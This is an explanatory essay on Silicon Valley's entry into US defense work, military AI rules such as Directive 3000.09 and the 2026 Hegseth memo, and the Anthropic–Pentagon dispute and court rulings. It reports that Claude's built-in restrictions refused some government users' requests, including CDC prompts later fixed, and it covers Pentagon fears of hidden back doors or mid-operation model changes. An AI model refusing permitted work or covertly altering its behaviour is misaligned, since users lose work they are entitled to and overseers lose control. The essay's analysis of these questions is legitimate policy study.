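# Does Silicon Valley's move into defense improve or endanger military AI governance?

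## How technology firms entered defense, and the rules that govern military AI

Military AI governance is the set of laws, policies, contracts, tests and oversight bodies that determine which AI a military may use, for what purposes, and who is responsible for the results. In the United States, most of this governance takes place within the Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War). Congress oversees the department, and suppliers set their own terms for the use of their products. For decades those suppliers were mainly prime contractors, the few large firms, such as Lockheed Martin, that hold the main weapons contracts. They have since been joined by venture-backed companies such as Palantir, which makes data and targeting software, and Anduril, which makes drones and other autonomous systems. More recently, the frontier labs, which develop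 the most capable general-purpose AI models, have also become suppliers.

Supporters of technology firms' move into defense expect better technology and better-informed limits on it. Critics expect the firms that profit from military AI to loosen the rules for it. Much of the disagreement is about who sets the limits on use, and whether oversight can remain effective when firms have close ties to government and the military buys quickly.

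### From Project Maven to the frontier labs

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because its analysts had far more drone video than they could watch. It planned to use machine-learning software to flag vehicles, buildings and people in the footage for a human to examine. Google supplied image-recognition technology without announcing it. When the news came out in March 2018, several thousand employees signed a letter demanding that the company leave the project and promise never to build technology for war, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google told staff that it would let the contract lapse the following year. It also published AI principles that ruled out weapons, but its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that Google would go on working with the armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

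Palantir took over Google's work on Project Maven in 2019, and the Maven Smart System, Palantir's command and targeting software, grew out of the project. The protest changed the supplier but not what the Pentagon was allowed to do, which shows a limit of company refusal as a form of governance.

Two other firms, Microsoft and Scale AI, never had a ban to reverse. Microsoft had sold to the Pentagon for decades. When employees objected in 2019 to an Army headset contract, chief executive Satya Nadella replied that the company would not withhold technology from the institutions of elected governments. Scale AI, which began by labeling training data for other companies' models, won a Pentagon agreement worth up to about $250 million in 2022 and a contract for AI-assisted military planning in March 2025.

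The reversals came within little more than a year. In January 2024 OpenAI deleted the ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy (its rules for what customers may do with its AI), though it kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons. That December it agreed to work with Anduril on defenses against drones. Meta's license for its downloadable Llama models had barred military use, but in November 2024 the company opened them to US defense agencies and their contractors. In May 2025 it joined Anduril to build headsets for soldiers. Google dropped its weapons pledge in February 2025, citing a global competition for AI leadership that it thought democracies should win. In December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth launched GenAI.mil, a platform for military personnel built on Google's Gemini. Arroyo (2025) reported in *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military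 AI Platform* that the platform was authorized to handle controlled unclassified information for tasks such as research and drafting documents.

Some executives also took roles in the defense establishment. Four accepted commissions in Detachment 201, an Army Reserve unit, in June 2025, and in September 2026 Hegseth named Elon Musk and Anduril co-founder Palmer Luckey among the co-directors of a project on the future of warfare, according to Vincent (2026) in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*.

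### The July 2025 awards and the money around them

The frontier labs took their largest step into defense on 14 July 2025, when the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Musk's xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The labs were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model uses software tools to carry out a series of steps. The office named warfighting, intelligence and business systems as areas of use, but Albon (2025) pointed out in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that it did not specify missions. The same announcement listed Palantir's Maven Smart System among the platforms through which the Pentagon already gave its staff access to commercial models, so the labs' products and Palantir's were coming together on one platform.

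An award's ceiling is the most the Pentagon may pay, and the amount it commits at signing can be lower. The Pentagon committed just under $2 million when it signed its agreement with OpenAI, according to its June 2025 notice. Anthropic described its own award as a two-year prototype agreement.

These two awards were other transaction agreements, a flexible kind of Pentagon contract that lies outside the main federal procurement rules. Congress allows them for prototypes, usually on the condition that a firm without a history of conventional defense contracts does a significant part of the work. If no such firm does, the project can still qualify if private parties pay at least a third of the cost. A new military use of commercial software can count as a prototype. The standard clauses on cost accounting, pricing data and intellectual property do not apply, so the Pentagon and the firm negotiate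 their own. If the first award was competitive and the prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can award a production contract without a new competition.

This flexibility can strengthen or weaken governance. A frontier lab can write its usage policy into the agreement more easily than into a standard contract. The Pentagon can also insist on terms that override that policy, or leave out audit rights that an ordinary contract would have included. The safeguards are those the parties negotiated, and outsiders rarely see the text.

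Venture investment in defense technology rose from about $27 billion in 2024 to about $49 billion in 2025, according to PitchBook, which tracks private investment. Anduril's funding round of June 2025 valued it at $30.5 billion, more than twice its value ten months earlier. But venture-backed firms received only about 1 percent of the Pentagon's contract money, by 2024 estimates. The four contract ceilings of July 2025 add up to $800 million, less than 0.2 percent of the roughly $445 billion that the Pentagon committed to contracts in fiscal 2024.

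The prime contractors still get most of the money, and the figures don't support claims that Silicon Valley is displacing them. But contract value is a poor measure of influence over governance. A fairly cheap software license can shape which targets a commander sees first, while a ship's hull that costs billions raises few questions about human judgment.

### The laws of war and Directive 3000.09

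The law of war sets the broadest limits on military AI, and it applies whatever technology a force uses. Commanders must distinguish combatants from civilians, take feasible precautions to spare civilians, and not launch attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the expected military advantage. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Governments have discussed one for more than a decade. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published by Just Security, attributes the lack of progress partly to disagreement over what counts as an autonomous weapon.

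The Pentagon also has its own policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, which ranks below the law. It first issued the directive in 2012, and the version now public, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), has been in force since 25 January 2023. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human to approve every strike, as the think tank CSIS stressed in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. People often believe it does one or the other, but the phrase "human in the loop" appears nowhere in it. The directive leaves open what counts as "appropriate". According to Just Security, US diplomats defended that vagueness in 2016 by arguing that the right level changes with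 the weapon and the setting.

The procedural requirements are firmer. Developers must put a weapon's hardware and software through realistic testing and evaluation, including against an adversary trying to defeat it. The weapon must stay within the time and area its operators intended, and if it cannot, it must stop or get further human input. Operators need controls they can understand and a clear way to switch functions off.

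An autonomous weapon also needs senior approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. Before fielding, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. If an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment change substantially, it needs both approvals again.

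Several kinds of weapon skip this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or target groups that an operator has selected
- weapons that defend bases, crewed platforms or deployed drones against incoming attack, if they strike objects and not people and an operator supervises them
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force (jamming, for example) against objects

The Pentagon also kept a power to waive the senior reviews, which Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized. The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons. The last exclusion matters a good deal for technology firms because software that ranks targets for a human to approve is arguably not a weapon system, and so would not need senior review.

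A weapon's category can also depend on how its users choose to operate it. Anduril's Altius drones can find and track targets and coordinate as a group, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decides whether to attack. Just Security used the drones to show that a weapon capable of acting alone may therefore count as semi-autonomous. Because the exemption depends on intended use, whoever documents that intention has considerable influence over whether it applies.

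It is hard to tell how much the review has restrained anyone. In 2022, ten years after the policy's first version, Michael Horowitz, the official then in charge of it, confirmed that no part of the Pentagon had yet triggered the full review process, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. That could mean the review deterred risky projects, or that nobody had proposed a weapon that needed it. The Pentagon has since declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

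In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days from early June to update the directive and told it to review the text every year after that. The deadline passed in early September 2026, and no new version appears to be public. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) had questioned whether 90 days was enough time to study the danger to US troops from their own side's weapons.

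### The 2020 principles and the January 2026 memo

The directive also ties AI in weapons to five ethical principles that the Pentagon adopted in February 2020. The advisory board that drafted them included technology executives, and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired it. Under the principles, personnel remain responsible for how they use AI and take deliberate steps to reduce unintended bias. The people who work with a system must understand it well enough to trace how it reached its results. Each system must have a well-defined use and be tested within that use, and operators must be able to shut it down if it behaves in unintended ways.

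In his AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026 to senior leaders, Hegseth said that the Pentagon must not use models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and that its models must be free of usage policies that may limit lawful military applications (Department of War, 2026). These demands came under a heading about clarifying "Responsible AI", but the memo mentions none of the five principles. *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (Defense One, 2026) noted this omission. It also noted that Hegseth had not explicitly rescinded the older expectations about human control, so commanders might interpret the two together in different ways. Hegseth did tell the CDAO to align all existing AI guidance with the memo, but the 2023 directive, which includes the 2020 principles, remained in effect.

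To carry out the second demand, Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause within 180 days, by early July 2026. Such a clause lets the government use a product for anything the law permits, even if the supplier's usage policy forbids it. The limits on use then depend on the law and the Pentagon's interpretation of it. Anthropic refused to accept that change, which led to an open dispute in February.

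The memo also changes how the Pentagon treats its internal checks. Hegseth listed test and evaluation, certification and contracting among the possible "blockers" to fast fielding, and set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. In a speech he called such barriers "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release and made that a primary criterion for buying them, though a month is little time to test a general-purpose model in realistic military conditions.

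Hegseth stated that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means getting a system to pursue the goals its designers and users intend. The case for speed is that a slower military may lose to a faster one, and delay in war does lead to deaths. But the memo does not define alignment or set a threshold at which a model would be too poorly aligned to field. Hegseth's judgment also applies to every system in advance, whereas the 2023 directive leaves the question to testing and review of each weapon.

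Trump's June memorandum is more careful in places. It calls for reliable, controllable systems and rigorous testing, and it keeps responsibility with commanders and agency heads. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz contrast that choice with using external regulators. Trump also rescinded the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and its associated guidance.

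Nearly all of these rules, including Directive 3000.09 and the 2020 principles, are executive policy rather than statute, and nothing in the January memo expressly exempts them from waiver by the Barrier Removal Board. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defense bill of June 2026 would write the directive's review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would require ways for a human to supervise and stop a weapon, records of how the weapon selected its targets, and a central database of failures and near misses. It would also forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The board could not waive these safeguards once they were law. In the same text, the committee largely endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to make the most of them.

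## The case that the move improves governance and the case that it endangers it

The Senate committee wanted more autonomous weapons and firmer rules for them. Few people who argue about Silicon Valley's role in defense give both aims equal weight. The companies that build military AI, and their investors, mostly worry that democracies will get too little of it too late. Some frontier lab executives want to sell to the Pentagon while ruling out a few uses. Human rights groups and a number of academics think the firms are making war less restrained. Other critics, mainly lawyers and policy analysts, care less about the firms' motives and blame Congress for leaving gaps in the law and the Pentagon for giving up the expertise it needs to supervise suppliers.

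### The builders and their backers

The best-known statement of the builders' case is *The Technological Republic*, a 2025 book by Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska. They argue that Silicon Valley owes the United States a "moral debt" (Fortune, 2026) and should help defend it. In April 2026 Palantir posted a 22-point summary on X, which DW likened to a political manifesto. According to Palantir's *The Technological Republic in Brief*, free societies need hard power, and "hard power in this century will be built on software".

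Others had made similar arguments in Washington. Alexandr Wang, who founded Scale AI, testified to a House subcommittee in 2023, and the record of that hearing, the House Armed Services Committee's *Man and Machine*, includes Wang's essay "The AI War and How to Win It". It also includes an essay by Marc Andreessen, whose venture firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in Anduril and other defense startups under the label "American Dynamism". Laid out in steps, the shared argument is:

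1. China and other rivals will build AI weapons whatever American companies do.
2. A democracy with weaker AI is more likely to face an attack, and to lose.
3. The best AI comes from commercial firms, so the Pentagon cannot keep up without them.
4. Therefore firms that refuse military work leave authoritarian governments to decide how armies use AI.

The best reply is that this argument supports building military AI but has no bearing on how to govern it. Someone could accept every step and still want each test and review in Directive 3000.09. To justify dropping safeguards, the builders also need to show that the safeguards slow development enough to lose the lead. Hegseth asserted something close to that in January but didn't estimate the delay.

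Builders often point to "military-civil fusion", Beijing's policy of drawing civilian companies and universities into defense work, and argue that if Chinese firms must help their army, American firms must help theirs. The claim about China needs checking. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examines who actually wins the Chinese military's AI contracts. It uses 2,857 award notices for AI-related work that the military published in 2023 and 2024, and classifies the 338 organizations that had won at least two.

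Almost three-quarters of those organizations were companies that reported no state ownership. They won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions. But the state-owned companies won more money, $242.9 million against $100.8 million, and their average contract was over four times as large. Eleven of the fifteen organizations with the most contracts were state-owned companies or research institutions with ties to the defense sector. iFlytek Digital was the only private firm to win at least 20 contracts.

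The data have serious gaps. They exclude classified contracts, about a quarter of the notices give no value, and a firm that reports no state ownership may still have hidden ties. McFaul and colleagues could not tell whether the fusion policy had caused the private firms' success. *China's Military AI Wish List*, a later paper from the same Georgetown University center, CSET, found the military's requests so specific that they were probably meant to attract commercial vendors. A Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Magzter read the 2025 data as a sign that China uses private firms and universities more systematically than the United States does. That comparison is hard to establish from a study that counted only Chinese contracts.

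China's military does buy AI from private companies, and the builders are right to take that seriously. But 3,789 organizations bid for this work, which looks more like a market than conscription, and established state suppliers still get the largest contracts. None of this shows that American firms have no choice about their terms of sale.

#### Competition

Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, blamed the state of US defense production on monopsony, a market with a single buyer. In *Testimony Before the Senate Armed Services Committee* (Sankar, 2025), he argued that the Pentagon's detailed requirements and "cost-plus" contracts, which repay a firm's costs and add a fee, drove out companies that also had civilian customers. *The Defense Reformation*, the 2024 essay he attached, counts 51 prime contractors in 1993 and five today. By his figures, firms that specialize in defense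 received 6 percent of spending on major weapons before the Berlin Wall fell and receive 86 percent now. He wants more competition, including between the military services, and far less process.

Silicon Valley's move into defense could improve governance because a buyer with several suppliers can drop one that performs badly or resists inspection. Fortune (2026) reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, wants several labs on "the same exact terms" because he needs redundancy. His plan would reduce vendor lock-in, where a buyer depends so heavily on one supplier that leaving is slow, costly or risky. It would also stop the labs from competing on safeguards, since they would all have to accept the same ones.

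Sankar's complaint about red tape has some independent support. For *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed business decision-makers at AI firms. They found the Pentagon an attractive customer despite its contracting rules, which Bowne ranked among the most significant obstacles. In *18 Ways To Leave Your Lover*, the defense analyst Michael Shoebridge (2024) called Sankar's diagnosis compelling but noted that Palantir stood to gain from it. Glickman (2025) was harsher in *The War Over Defense Tech*, arguing that firms such as Palantir and Anduril call for a revival of US industrial policy while threatening its foundations.

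Palantir's own ambitions are awkward for the argument. *From blitzkrieg to blitzscaling*, by the political theorist Elke Schwarz (2025), quotes a 2020 filing in which the company described itself as working toward "becoming the central operating system for all US defense programs". If it succeeded, the Pentagon would have one dominant supplier in place of five. Sankar also cites as a model Admiral Hyman Rickover, who built the Navy's nuclear submarines and wrote many of the safety standards that he then enforced. But Rickover was a government officer. His example might justify combining the jobs of builder and inspector inside the state, but it gives no reason to trust a vendor with both.

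#### Precision and records

Palmer Luckey of Anduril bases his case for military AI on protecting civilians. After a 2025 TED talk, he said there is "no moral high ground" in a land mine that can't tell a school bus full of children from Russian armor, according to TechRadar. Defence Connect's *No moral high ground in losing autonomous systems war, says Luckey* reported that he has called refusing AI that could produce better results "an abdication of responsibility". In 2022 he said that Anduril would always keep a "human in the loop", according to the University of Technology Sydney (2022). But by October 2024 he was endorsing fully autonomous weapons and contradicting one of his co-founders, according to Slashdot's *Anduril Founder Luckey*.

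Luckey's argument works if smarter weapons replace cruder ones strike for strike, but it weakens if the technology makes strikes so easy that an army carries out many more of them. Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, reported Sankar's claim that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. Sankar offered this as evidence that AI speeds up a process and does not pick targets. But assuming 40-hour weeks, his figures imply that the labor needed to plan each strike has fallen from about four hours to about 14 seconds. Even if each strike is more accurate, the total number of civilian deaths could rise.

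Builders also say that software improves accountability, because it can log what an operator saw, who approved a strike and when. That would be an improvement over phone calls and slides. However, a logged approval doesn't show that the person had time to think about it. Rozouvan, in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, found that parts of Palantir's platform can run automatically from sensor to weapon once a human has approved the target, so much depends on how well that person makes that one decision.

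### Suppliers who want to set limits

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts much of the builders' case. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve military superiority. But he has refused to let the Pentagon use Anthropic's models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. He told CBS that the law has not "caught up" with AI and that developers see the technology "on the front line", Pirate Wires (2026) reported. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, argued in 2018 that technology companies would lose their voice in the debate over responsible use if they withdrew from military work. Sam Altman also chose to work with the Pentagon, and OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work after Anthropic's talks failed.

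Supporters of the move argue that the armed forces will use frontier models whether or not any particular lab sells them. They also argue that a model's developer knows best where it fails, and that Congress may take years to write rules for it. A supplier can put limits in a contract and warn officers about misuse, which a company that stays away cannot do. If all this is true, selling with conditions does more good than refusing to sell.

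Michael objects that a company can't foresee what a military will need. He told Pirate Wires that he could not list "every exception for a three-million-person department". In one of his scenarios, a hypersonic missile attack leaves 90 seconds to respond. He said Anthropic suggested that he call each time he needed an exception, an account the company has called "patently false". The deeper problem, whoever is right about that exchange, is that voters can't remove the head of a lab for setting bad limits, as they can a government. But Michael wants an "any lawful use" clause instead, and Amodei objects that the law permits too much.

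A supplier's influence also depends on how hard it is to replace, as Google's exit from Project Maven showed. Sankar said in October 2026 that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's models with no operational impact. Later that month, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate substitute.

#### The split among AI safety writers

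Sankar has blamed fear of AI on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. He called it a "millenarian doomsday cult" and said most of America's roughly 2,000 AI researchers share its worldview. But effective altruists and AI safety researchers disagree with one another about military AI.

Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, answered Amodei in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He argued that neither democracies nor China can win a race to build AI smarter than people while nobody knows how to control it. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, took an approach closer to the defense establishment's in a paper with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that states deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage one another's projects.

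The field is also divided over autonomous weapons. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has campaigned for a treaty against them. In a 2022 report for Founders Pledge, which advises donors, Christian Ruhl urged philanthropists to look beyond a ban and work on the risk that military AI escalates a conflict between major powers.

Much of this disagreement is about which danger is greater, losing control of advanced AI or letting an authoritarian state get it first. People also disagree about how a safety-minded supplier affects the AI race. Amodei hopes such a supplier can influence the others, while critics such as Tegmark expect it to become one more competitor.

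### Opponents of the move

Schwarz's critique begins with the finances of venture capital. A fund usually has about ten years to pay back its investors. Most of the startups it backs fail or disappoint, and around 6 percent of deals produce 60 percent of the returns, so the successful ones may have to grow 50- or 100-fold. Defense rarely offered such growth. A startup sold to a prime contractor typically fetched a multiple of one or two, compared with ten or fifteen in software.

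Her main argument from this is that investors in venture-backed defense firms have a strong reason to change the Pentagon itself. The firms must grow very quickly, and the Pentagon's normal way of buying is too slow for them. If the investors succeed, she argues, the military will adopt a tolerance for error that may suit consumer software but is dangerous in decisions about killing.

She has good evidence for the first part. Two founders of the Pentagon's innovation unit wrote that chief executives trying to book revenue before their next funding round could not wait up to two years for a contract. More than 50 former Pentagon officials had gone to work for venture firms. She also finds the investors' language in official documents, such as a 2022 prototyping guide that recommends a "fail fast, fail cheap" approach. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, said at an Andreessen Horowitz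 event in 2024 that "moving fast and breaking things is necessary to win wars".

The best reply is that a change in vocabulary doesn't prove a change in conduct. Hicks added that the law and the Constitution must never be broken. Early failure in a prototype can be a sign of good testing. Prime contractors have also long lobbied and hired former officials. When Palantir sued the Army in 2016 for shutting it out of a competition, the judge agreed with Palantir. Schwarz concedes that military buying may need an overhaul and that some autonomy could bring an advantage in combat. Her case is strong on investors' motives and changes in procurement but weaker on what happens in war, where she mostly describes likely effects and documents few actual ones.

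She also suggests that war may be the best catalyst for the growth investors need. The Quincy Institute's *How VC is Busting the Military Industrial Complex* (2024) makes the related claim that new weapons will create demand for places to test them in battle. But by Schwarz's own account, investors have an easier way to profit. A startup's valuation can rise merely because a war with China seems plausible, and investors can sell before anyone learns whether it will happen.

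Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, argued in 2024 with Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker that policymakers had concentrated on whether chatbots could help someone make a bioweapon, and had neglected the use of the same models in surveillance and targeting. Those models learn from civilians' personal data, and their security flaws carry over into military use. More recently she criticized Pentagon contracts under which the labs would forecast the dangers of their own products. According to the AI Now Institute, she called this a conflict of interest and wanted independent assessments. The labs know things about their models that outsiders don't, so their forecasts are worth having, as long as someone else makes the final judgment.

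Human Rights Watch and the coalition it helped to found, Stop Killer Robots, want a treaty on autonomous weapons. They argue that such a weapon could kill civilians and leave no one answerable, because nobody can punish a machine, and a commander or programmer who could not have predicted an unlawful attack may escape blame too. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed banning autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot adequately predict, along with those that target people, and limiting the rest.

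A treaty would bind only the countries that join it, and the main military powers have shown little interest. It would also miss much of what technology firms sell, such as software that recommends targets to a human. Still, the Red Cross and Luckey disagree less than their public statements suggest. His favorite example is a mine that spares a school bus and destroys a tank. A tank is military by nature, so the Red Cross would restrict such a mine but not necessarily ban it.

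### Missing law and lost expertise

Toh and Mullins tell much the same history as Sankar, but they think the Pentagon gave away too much control over its suppliers, while Sankar thinks it has too much. In the Second World War, they write, government planners dictated the terms on which industry made weapons. From the late 1970s the government increasingly outsourced its technology development, and it lost much of its own ability to build weapons, maintain systems and manage purchases. Officials expected competition to bring faster and cheaper innovation, but the industry consolidated into a handful of firms.

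The main example in the case against the move is the Maven Smart System. Taxpayers funded its development, but Palantir owns the platform and licenses it to the military. The Pentagon gets most of its commercial AI under similar terms, which limits its ability to examine the models and data used in life-and-death decisions.

Toh and Mullins argue that officials can't enforce a limit on a system they can't inspect, and that inspecting it takes technical staff, access and control of the data. The Pentagon has given up much of this capacity. Without it, a careful supplier is almost as hard to supervise as a careless one. They conclude that the government should rebuild that capacity, starting with data, and accept the extra cost and inefficiency, but they would still let it buy commercial technology.

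Others in this camp focus on the law. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, stressed the limits of governing by contract in a 2026 essay for Lawfare. In ITIF's *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (2026), Daniel Castro argues that Congress should set the boundaries for surveillance and autonomous weapons, rather than leaving them to a vendor's terms or pressure from the executive branch.

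Anke Allenhöfer, lead counsel at a defense technology company, is more hopeful about contracts. In the Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026), she points out that engineers make many of the choices that determine whether a weapon can comply with the law of war, and that these choices are costly to reverse. A government could exclude bidders that fail its legal criteria, favor systems whose decisions it can trace, and require new reviews after major updates. She accepts that none of this replaces binding law. These measures also require a buyer who wants such safeguards. Allenhöfer warns that responsible firms lose out when buyers care mainly about cost, schedule and performance, and Hegseth's January memo stresses speed.

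The most serious objection to rebuilding state capacity is that a more expert Pentagon wouldn't necessarily be more restrained. If it owned its models and employed its own engineers, no supplier could refuse its requests. It might also repeat the old failures of its centralized planning, which Bill Greenwalt, an acquisition specialist quoted by Sankar, compares to Soviet management. Rebuilding state capacity would therefore also require new law.

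### Two disputes that evidence can inform

Evidence can help answer who sets the limits on use, but it can't settle whether a machine should ever decide to kill a person, or how much risk a country should accept to stay ahead of a rival. Amodei expects a supplier's conditions to change what the military does, but his approach has little effect beyond his own company if the Pentagon responds to a refusal by buying a similar model on looser terms. Michael expects the law and the Pentagon's own policies to be enough. That assurance is weak if no law or binding policy forbids the uses that Anthropic refused.

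Evidence can also show whether oversight stays independent and competent. Sankar's theory predicts that the Pentagon will be able to switch suppliers easily, while Toh and Mullins predict that it will struggle. Other signs are whether government testers can find faults without the vendor's help and whether officials with no stake in a product can stop its use. Influence is harder to prove. Palantir spent more than $2 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026, according to the Revolving Door Project, but that figure doesn't show whether the spending changed any decision.

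## Who decides how the military may use a company's AI

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in 2024. Anthropic's terms for military customers were looser than its public ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. For well over a year the Pentagon treated neither limit as a security problem, and it cleared Anthropic for top secret work while both were in force. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives the fullest public account of how that arrangement broke down.

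### From contract talks to a blacklist

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses", a demand that Hegseth later extended to all AI contracts in his January memo. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two of them. Amodei and Michael exchanged draft wording by email for three months.

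Amodei objected to autonomous weapons mainly on technical grounds, because he thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for a task in which mistakes kill people. His objections to surveillance were both technical and legal. He argued that the model might gather more about Americans than its user intended, and that Congress wrote the existing laws before AI could analyze personal data on a large scale. For example, agencies have bought Americans' location data from brokers without a warrant, and a model that combines such records into individual profiles makes each purchase far more revealing. Amodei told Michael that the limits came from knowledge of how the models fail, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

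The Pentagon's case begins with accountability, since voters can remove a government but not a supplier's executives. In a four-page memo of 2 March, Michael argued that Anthropic's terms amounted to a veto over operations. He feared that the company could disable Claude or alter its behavior during an operation, and he described the model as a black box that might contain hidden biases or back doors. He also cited an Anthropic executive's question to a military software vendor about Claude's use in an active operation. If a commander doubts that software will perform a lawful task, that doubt alone means keeping a substitute ready or planning without the software. Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, accepted in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but not that a critical supplier may keep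 control over lawful uses.

The fear of a remote shutdown is the weakest part of this case. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot see, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. To update Claude, the company must train a new model, which the Pentagon and its contractors test before use. Government lawyers replied that AI models are too enormous and opaque to evaluate like physical hardware, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. That is a serious problem, but it applies to every lab's models.

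A narrower remedy was also available. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that Trump's June memorandum required vendors to get government approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that forces depend on. Such a rule addresses sudden shutdowns and still lets a supplier negotiate limits on use, but it does not address refusals that a lab trained into the model before delivery.

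Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a legal finding that a supplier endangers national security systems and must be barred from them, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

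The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. Michael then emailed Amodei a contract draft with the comment "I think we are very close here". On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks.

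### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth based the designation on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge it in a different court for each. Its challenge under the older statute, section 3252, came before Judge Rita Lin in California. Challenges under the other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its speech. The Pentagon had accepted the two limits, the private talks had stayed cordial, and nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute appeared in the press. Michael wrote that the risk had grown because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also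 held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting, because it had not shown that there was an emergency.

Lin relied on the word "adversary" in Section 3252, which covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system. She took this to mean covert acts, not an open argument over contract terms. The law also requires the secretary to determine that less intrusive measures would not work, and Lin found no sign that Hegseth had considered any, though he could have stopped buying Claude. The government conceded that no statute supported his order to contractors to cut all ties with Anthropic.

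Lin's ruling gave Anthropic no say over military operations. She accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI vendor it likes. Even if a supplier won its case completely, it would be protected from punishment, but the Pentagon would not have to accept the supplier's limits.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Congress worded the 2018 act more broadly, to cover the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product so as to deny or disrupt its use. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, gave "manipulate" and "deny" dictionary meanings that require no bad motive, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a trade group that had filed a brief for Anthropic.

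On that interpretation, restrictions built openly into a model can be a supply chain risk. Katsas noted in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The question about the overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. Lin had given such incidents little weight. Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. Amodei had also assured the Pentagon that he had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

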